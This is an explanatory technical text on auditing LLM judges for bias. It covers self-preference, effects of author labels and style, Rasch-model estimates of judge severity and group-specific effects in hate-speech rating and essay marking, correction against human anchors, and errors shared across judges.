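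Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models using pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. They counted how often each model picked its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it picked a designated answer when both answers came from other models.

| Model | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
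|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat Flash | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three showed no clear preference. More capable models were not reliably less biased. Asking models to choose between answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately before giving a verdict reduced the bias of the worst-affected models by 31.5% on average.

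Subtracting the baseline corrects only for the effect of order, although Yang and colleagues say it removes general preferences such as a preference for long answers. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so the baseline is on average half the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will still appear to favour itself. Llama 3.2 3B appears impartial only because it rarely picked the same answer in both orders, doing so in about 1.4% of baseline pairs.

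A better control comes from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. When a judge's own answer is wrong, the question is probably hard for it, so it may choose badly whoever wrote the answers. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

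On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of winning. It gave other models' inferior answers 32.3%, so only 6.8 percentage points were self-preference. In reproductions of four earlier studies, controlling for how a judge rates other models' inferior answers removed an average of 89.6% of the measured bias, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Wataoka and colleagues' formula lacks this control, so the 0.52 it gives for GPT-4 is best read as an upper estimate.

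### Author labels in filenames

A judge might also favour a text because it is labelled as the work of the judge's own model. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested four of Popov's own unpublished texts under filenames such as "Document_from_Claude.md" and "Document_from_Sergey.md". GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing from 0 to 10, with 152 repeats for each text and filename.

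Compared with a rival's label, a judge's own label changed the average score by only −0.04 points for GPT, −0.10 for Claude and +0.05 for Gemini. Some effects on individual texts were large, and they went in both directions. For example, Claude gave one text 0.75 points more under its own label than under its rivals' labels, and another 0.56 points less. With only four texts, the averages could easily have been different.

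In a second experiment, Popov used 90 texts written by the three model families to compare the effect of the label with the effect of the writing. The second column shows how much higher the judge scored its own family's texts when no author was named, after adjusting for how high the judge's scores were in general and how well each family's texts scored in general.

| Judge | Own family's writing, no author label | Own label instead of a rival's, on own family's writing |
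|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

The writing affected the judges' preferences far more than the label did, so hiding authors' names would leave most of this self-preference in place. No people rated the texts, so the results can't rule out that a judge favoured its own family's writing for its real merits.

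For technical reasons, Popov put the filename in the prompt instead of uploading a file. In a small check on one text, the label "Claude" raised Claude's average score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was in the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when the file was uploaded. An auditor should therefore deliver documents the way the real system does.

### When a style bias becomes a group disparity

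A style bias disadvantages a group only if the group's texts differ in that style. Suppose a share q_a of group a's answers and q_b of group b's use markdown, and the answers are otherwise equally good. In a random pair with one answer from each group, the chance that only a's answer is formatted is q_a(1 − q_b), and the chance that only b's is formatted is q_b(1 − q_a). The difference is q_a − q_b, so

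group a's net advantage = style bias × (q_a − q_b)

Claude Sonnet 4 has a style bias of 0.68. When one group uses markdown in 60% of its answers and the other in 35%, the resulting advantage is 0.68 × 0.25, or 17 percentage points. If both groups used markdown equally often, the advantage would be zero, however strong the bias.

The formula assumes that the judge rewards formatting equally in both groups, which may be false. Soumik warns that style bias could disadvantage *models* trained on less markdown, but didn't compare groups of human authors. To find out whether people are affected, the auditor can run an experiment on their real texts:

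1. Count how often the feature appears in each group's texts.
2. Make a version of each text without the feature, and have people check that the content is the same.
3. Have the judge score both versions in separate requests.
4. Subtract the gap between groups in the edited texts from the gap in the originals.

For example, if the two groups' average scores are 3.9 and 3.5 for the originals and 3.6 and 3.4 for the edited versions, the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and formatting accounts for half of it. The rest may reflect real differences in quality or another bias. As with dialect pairs, people should also score both versions without knowing which group each writer belongs to. If the gap in their scores shrinks by the same amount, the judge is applying the same standard as people, and the question is whether that standard is fair.

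Length is harder to test because shortening an essay usually removes content. Statistically adjusting scores for word count is a common shortcut, but longer essays may also contain more evidence, and the adjustment would treat credit for that evidence as bias. Padding the shorter essays without adding information, as in Soumik's test, is safer.

Self-preference can create a disparity if one group gets more help from the judge's own model. Suppose Gemini is the judge, and it wrote half of the essays from one school and a fifth of those from another. With the 0.55-point bonus that Popov measured, the first school would gain about 0.17 points out of 10 more than the second on average. Position bias can also create a disparity when order is related to group, for instance if an employer's software compares applicants in alphabetical order and surnames differ between ethnic groups. Randomizing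 the order removes this disparity on average, but individual applicants can still lose because of their position.

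## Modelling the judge as a rater with its own severity

Two examiners can rank essays in nearly the same order even though one gives much lower marks. Educational researchers estimate each examiner's strictness from the marks and adjust for it. The same statistical methods work for an LLM judge that gives scores, and they can show whether the judge is strict with everyone or only with some groups. Unlike identity swaps, they don't require two versions of each text.

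### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, treats a rating as the sum of several separate influences, or facets. When rater j rates text n on question i,

log(P_k / P_k−1) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

P_k is the probability of rating k, and P_k−1 is the probability of the next lower rating. θ_n is the level of the measured property in the text, such as an essay's quality or a comment's hatefulness. δ_i is the difficulty of the question. For example, few comments call for genocide, so a question about genocide has a higher difficulty than one about rudeness. α_j is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for moving up to rating k. θ_n, δ_i, α_j and τ_k are all in logits, the unit of log-odds. Adding 1 logit multiplies the odds by 2.72.

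Suppose raters say whether a comment insults a group, with 0 for no, 1 for unsure and 2 for yes. The comment's hatefulness is 1.0, the question's difficulty is 0.2, and the thresholds are −0.5 and 0.5. For a rater with a severity of 0.3, the log-odds are

- 1 rather than 0: 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0, which means odds of 2.72
- 2 rather than 1: 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0, which means odds of 1

The probabilities of the three ratings are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2.72 : 2.72, or 16%, 42% and 42%, and the average rating is 1.27. A rater with a severity of 1.3 would give the same comment a rating of 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 42%, 42% and 16%, for an average of 0.73.

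The word "severity" can mislead in hate speech research, because a severe rater is one who gives low ratings. Low ratings are harsh on the writer in essay marking, but when a high rating means "more hateful", a severe rater flags less text as hateful.

### Strict with everyone, or only about some groups

To test for group differences, the auditor adds a term for each combination of judge and group:

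log(P_k / P_k−1) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k − β_jm

β_jm is the change in judge j's severity when the text is about group m, or by a member of it. A β other than zero is a case of differential rater functioning. Here are three invented judges answering the question about insults. The comments about group b really are more insulting than those about group a, by 0.5 logits.

| | Severity | β for group a | β for group b | Average rating, a | Average rating, b |
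|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Judge 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Judge 3 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.86 | 1.39 |

All three judges rate comments about group b higher. For Judges 1 and 2, the difference in how insulting the comments are explains the whole gap. Judge 2 also gives lower ratings to all comments. Judge 3 has almost the same overall average as Judge 1, but its odds of giving the next higher rating are e^0.5, or 1.65, times as high for a comment about group b as for an equally insulting comment about group a.

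Measurement invariance requires every β to be zero. Wang and Song's excess error tests for the same property with identically worded sentences. The Rasch model instead estimates how hateful each comment is, so it can use real posts, but an error in that estimate can look like bias in the judge.

Another method is to fit the model separately to the texts about each group, with the question difficulties held fixed, and compare the judge's severity across groups. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) used both methods on 4,276 human raters, and the results correlated at 0.77.

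### Nine LLMs on a human hate speech scale

In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) built the Measuring Hate Speech corpus around this model. Its 11,143 raters answered ten questions about comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The questions ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for mass killing. The model combined the answers into one hatefulness score for each of the 50,070 comments.

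In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (August 2026) put the same ten questions about 5,990 of the comments to nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They first built a scale from the LLMs' answers alone. It ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (rank correlation 0.916).

On the most severe questions, the LLMs needed a more extreme comment than people did before they agreed that it dehumanized a group or called for violence or genocide. But they applied the general label "hate speech" more readily. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the local language. Two of the nine LLMs said that this dehumanized its target, compared with 65% of the human raters. Another comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and LLMs called it violent, but 75% of people and only one LLM called it genocidal.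 A platform that replaced human raters with these LLMs would probably remove more under a general rule against hate speech and less under a specific rule against dehumanization.

The LLMs' thresholds for moving up the answer scale also followed no overall order on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. Each step up the scale, say from "agree" to "strongly agree", should have a higher threshold than the step below it. If the thresholds are out of order, some option is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment.

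A standard agreement check would have missed this. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.758 for the LLMs on the violence question and 0.697 for the human raters. Judges that all jump from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" will agree closely with each other, but their middle options provide little information about degree. The usual remedy is to merge options. The genocide question had already been reduced to two because human raters had similar trouble with it.

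### Severity and capability

Sachdeva and Boudol then placed the LLMs on the human scale. They fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, and estimated each LLM's severity from 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median person, so they flagged more readily. GPT-5.4 was the closest to people, at −0.18 logits, and Llama 3.3 70B was the furthest, below −1.

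They repeated this with 33 models and compared severity with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. The correlation was 0.52, so more capable models tended to flag less. But capability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in severity (0.52² ≈ 0.27). Models from the same company also often differed widely, so an auditor still has to measure the severity of the specific judge.

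Severity also depends on the prompt. Reversing the order of the questions, so that genocide came first, made most of the nine models flag less. The change was statistically significant for the four with the lowest capability scores. For GPT-OSS 120B, the reversal cut the odds of choosing the next higher rating by 46%. Asking the questions one at a time made MiniMax M2.5 flag more, moving its severity from −0.40 to −1.03.

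### Results for targeted groups

For the group terms, Sachdeva and Boudol again used the 5,990 comments. Each had been rated by at least four people, at least 75% of whom agreed on which group it targeted. The 14 groups in the results cover gender, race and ethnicity, religion, and sexuality. With nine models, this gives 126 values of β, which they report as odds ratios, e^β. A ratio above 1 means that the model is *less* likely than its general severity would predict to give a more hateful rating to comments about that group, and a ratio below 1 means that it is more likely to.

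Of the 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant. Chance would produce about 13, even at the loosest threshold that the paper marks, 10%.

| Comments targeting | Odds ratios | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | Below 1 for all nine models | Flagged more readily |
| Jewish people | Below 1 for most models | Flagged more readily by most |
| Gay people | Generally above 1, most of them significant | Flagged less readily |
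| Black people | Generally above 1 for the more capable models, below 1 for all the less capable ones | Depends on the model |

Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the largest number of significant terms, which makes them the most sensitive to the target's identity. For the other ten groups, the paper describes no trend common to the models.

The split for Black people complicates the choice of a judge. A platform that switched to a more capable model would probably flag fewer comments overall, with an especially large drop for comments about Black people, including hateful ones.

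These ratios are relative to each model's own severity. Suppose a model's severity α is −0.5 and its β for gay people is 0.2, an odds ratio of 1.22. Its severity for comments about gay people is then α + β = −0.3, so it flags them less readily than it flags other comments but still more readily than the median person does. An odds ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a model misses more hate than people would, so an auditor should report α + β as well as β.

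A group term also pools hateful and harmless comments, so the low ratios for Muslims could mean that the models catch more of the hate against Muslims, that they wrongly flag more harmless comments about them, or both. The auditor still needs the two error rates to find out which.

### Essay marks 219 points apart

The same month, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reported an audit of essay marking whose hypotheses and analysis rules were fixed before any data came in. Twelve LLM judges marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays from the ASAP collection.

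On the ENEM essays, Llama 3.3 70B's average mark was 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 189 points below it, a range of 219 points. But their correlations with the human marks were .50 and .53, and all twelve judges had correlations between .47 and .56. Like the AUC, a correlation doesn't change when a judge marks every essay too low by the same amount.

Human examiners differ much less, at least after training. Each ASAP essay has marks from two trained raters, whose averages were about 1% of the scale apart. The highest and lowest averages among the LLM judges were 15% to 33% of the scale apart. Comparing the range of eleven judges with the gap between two people exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the LLMs' were 8 to 15 times as large.

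Averaging repeated marks of the same essay doesn't correct for a judge's severity. Most judges gave nearly the same mark each time, so the average is still too low or too high.

A judge that is equally strict with every group can still cause unequal harm when there is a pass mark. Suppose a judge takes 100 points off every essay and the pass mark is 600. If 10% of one group's essays and 25% of another's deserve scores from 600 to 699, the judge wrongly fails 10% of the first group's essays and 25% of the second's. Every β is zero here, and the remedy is to correct the judge's general severity.

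### New versions, new severities

Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays.

| Change of model | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family. If an exam board marked one school's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and another's with Sonnet 4.6, it would find a gap of 133 points between equally good schools. The provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, before it could mark the English essays.

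Sunkavalli had predicted that such changes would be silent, shifting severity without changing agreement with human marks. The data refuted this, because agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. But an exam board can't tell from a change in agreement whether marks went up or down, or by how much.

A better check is to have both versions mark the same few essays and compare their average marks with a paired t-test. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change required about 100 essays.

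### Anchoring to human marks

To correct a judge's severity, an exam board can have people mark a sample of essays, called anchors, that the judge also marks. The board subtracts the judge's average from the human average and adds the difference to every later mark the judge gives. Sunkavalli tested this on essays outside the anchor sample. The error in the table is the root mean square difference from the human mark, averaged over the judges.

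| Correction | Error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Average difference, 10 anchors | 167 |
| Average difference, 30 anchors | 162 |
| Average difference, 100 anchors | 160 |
| Straight-line adjustment, 100 anchors | 154 |

Ten anchors bring most of the benefit. The remaining error comes mainly from disagreement about individual essays, which no general adjustment can remove. Before anchoring, with a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays by the human standard. Anchoring cut this to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so Nova Lite still misjudged about a quarter of the essays. Anchoring each version separately also removed the false 133-point drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, leaving an error that would usually be within 13 points.

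A single adjustment doesn't change a gap between groups. If a judge marks one group 100 points too low and another 140 points too low, adding 120 to every mark leaves a 40-point gap. The auditor needs anchors from each group, and many more than ten. After correction, the differences between a judge's marks and the human marks have a standard deviation of about 160 points. With 100 anchors per group, the 95% margin on the difference between two groups' adjustments is

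1.96 × √(160²/100 + 160²/100) = 44 points

A 40-point bias would therefore be too small to detect. Cutting the margin to 20 points would take about 490 anchors per group. Changes between versions are much easier to detect. Both versions mark the same essays, so most of the disagreement about individual essays cancels out.

### When severity depends on the essay

Neither of Sunkavalli's collections includes the writers' demographics, so Sunkavalli couldn't test for bias against groups of students. In exploratory analyses, Sunkavalli found that a judge's severity changes with the material. Between the ENEM and ASAP essays, the changes ranged from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human marks, and Sunkavalli flagged 5 of the 11 judges as functioning differently. The two collections differ in language, type of essay, marking scheme and human markers, so the cause is unclear. But severity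 changed by nearly as much (−0.79 to +0.41) when the judges gave the same Portuguese essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones. An adjustment calculated for one marking scheme may therefore be wrong for another.

Severity also seemed to depend on essay quality. On average, the judges marked the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact of errors in the human marks. Essays with the highest human marks are more likely to have been marked generously, so almost any second marker would mark them lower.

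The ASAP essays allow a fairer test because each has two human marks. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's mark and compared the judges with the second rater. In two of the four essay sets, all 11 judges still compressed the scale, marking weak essays relatively high and strong ones relatively low. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

Compression can look like group bias. If one group writes more of the strongest essays, a judge that compresses the scale will have a positive β for that group even if it scores equally good essays the same regardless of group. The auditor should therefore compare groups at similar levels of quality.

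*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) does this with 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The study divided the essays, written by native speakers of 11 languages, into three proficiency bands and had an open-weight LLM mark them. Within every band, speakers of European languages got higher marks than speakers of East Asian languages, and the languages ranked in nearly the same order in all three. The model may be reacting to features of the writing that the official marking scheme doesn't count, which would be bias. But with only three bands, essays in the same band can still differ in quality, and that could explain some of the gap.

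### Overlapping ratings and fit

The Rasch model can separate a rater's severity from the texts only if the raters' work overlaps. If one judge rated only comments about Muslims and another only comments about Christians, a difference in their ratings could come from either the judges or the comments. Kennedy and colleagues gave each rater 26 comments, 6 from a shared reference set, and had four people rate each of the other comments. This linked all the raters in a single network. They also made sure everyone saw comments from across the range of hatefulness.

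Every LLM judge can rate every text, so overlapping ratings are cheap to collect. Sunkavalli's study made more than 110,000 calls to the judges for about $460. To estimate β, each judge must also rate plenty of texts from every group.

The auditor then checks whether the ratings behave as the model predicts. A common statistic is infit:

infit = sum of (rating − predicted average)² / sum of predicted variances

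An infit of 1 is ideal. In the earlier example, the rater with a severity of 0.3 has a predicted average of 1.27 and a predicted variance of 0.51. If that rater's squared differences from 1.27 averaged 1.02 over many such comments, infit would be 2, and the ratings would be too erratic for a single severity to describe them well. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) treats values outside 0.5 to 1.5 as a warning.

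Sunkavalli's infit values ran from 0.11 to 0.78, so the marks were too predictable. Each judge gave an essay's five marks in one reply, and a good general impression probably raised all of them together. Marks linked in this way contain less information than five independent ones, so the model's usual margins of error are too narrow. Sunkavalli therefore confirmed the main results with raw averages and by resampling whole essays. Asking for each mark separately roughly halved the correlation between the leftover errors. Sachdeva and Boudol's models also answered all ten questions in one reply, so the count of 82 significant group terms may be too high.

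### Effects that don't simply add up

The model adds its terms together, so it assumes that a judge with a severity of 0.5 is 0.5 logits stricter on every text. The compressed essay marks violate this assumption. Including a β for each group relaxes it, but only for differences that the auditor thought to include. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists other assumptions that may be unrealistic, such as that a rater's severity and consistency don't depend on the order of the texts, and develops a more flexible model.

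Adjusting for severity also can't make a judge reliable on the same texts as people. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to scores from eight human raters and from 17 open-weight LLMs, each of which had scored 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The human and LLM quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37. For the errors remaining after adjusting for severity, the correlation was only 0.09, so people and LLMs mostly scored different summaries inconsistently. Adding a term for each combination of rater and criterion raised this correlation only to 0.12.

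### Errors that the judges share

Without human anchors, an auditor can't detect a bias that all the judges share. Suppose every judge on a panel rates comments about Muslims 0.4 logits too high. If the auditor builds the scale from the judges' ratings alone, the model will estimate that those comments are 0.4 logits more hateful than they are, and every β will be zero. On a correct scale, each judge would have a β of −0.4. Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine of their models flagged comments about Muslims more readily, which they could detect because they used the human scale.

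Using judges from different companies gives little protection. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

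A majority vote of all nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. With the same accuracies but independent errors, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli didn't test whether the shared errors fall more heavily on some social groups, but an auditor shouldn't take a unanimous panel as evidence that they fall evenly.

### Anchors that may be biased

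Human anchors solve this problem only if the people who rated them treat the groups alike. Kennedy and colleagues warn that raters can agree closely on a biased assessment. If they do, an accurate judge will look biased, as it does when an auditor counts its errors against biased labels.

Sachdeva and colleagues found that raters of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus tended to see more hate in comments about their own racial group, with significant effects for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters. The researchers also compared each rater's severity for comments about white people with their severity for comments about Black people. The median difference was 0.35 logits for Black raters, who were more sensitive to comments about Black people, and −0.03 for white raters.

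The choice of anchor raters can therefore change the result of an audit. Suppose a judge treats comments about Black and white people as the median white rater does. Measured against the median Black rater, its severity would be 0.38 logits too high for comments about Black people relative to those about white people, an odds ratio of 1.46. Individual raters varied widely within both groups. When enough people from each group have rated the anchors, the auditor can build a separate scale from each group's ratings and report the judge's β on each scale.
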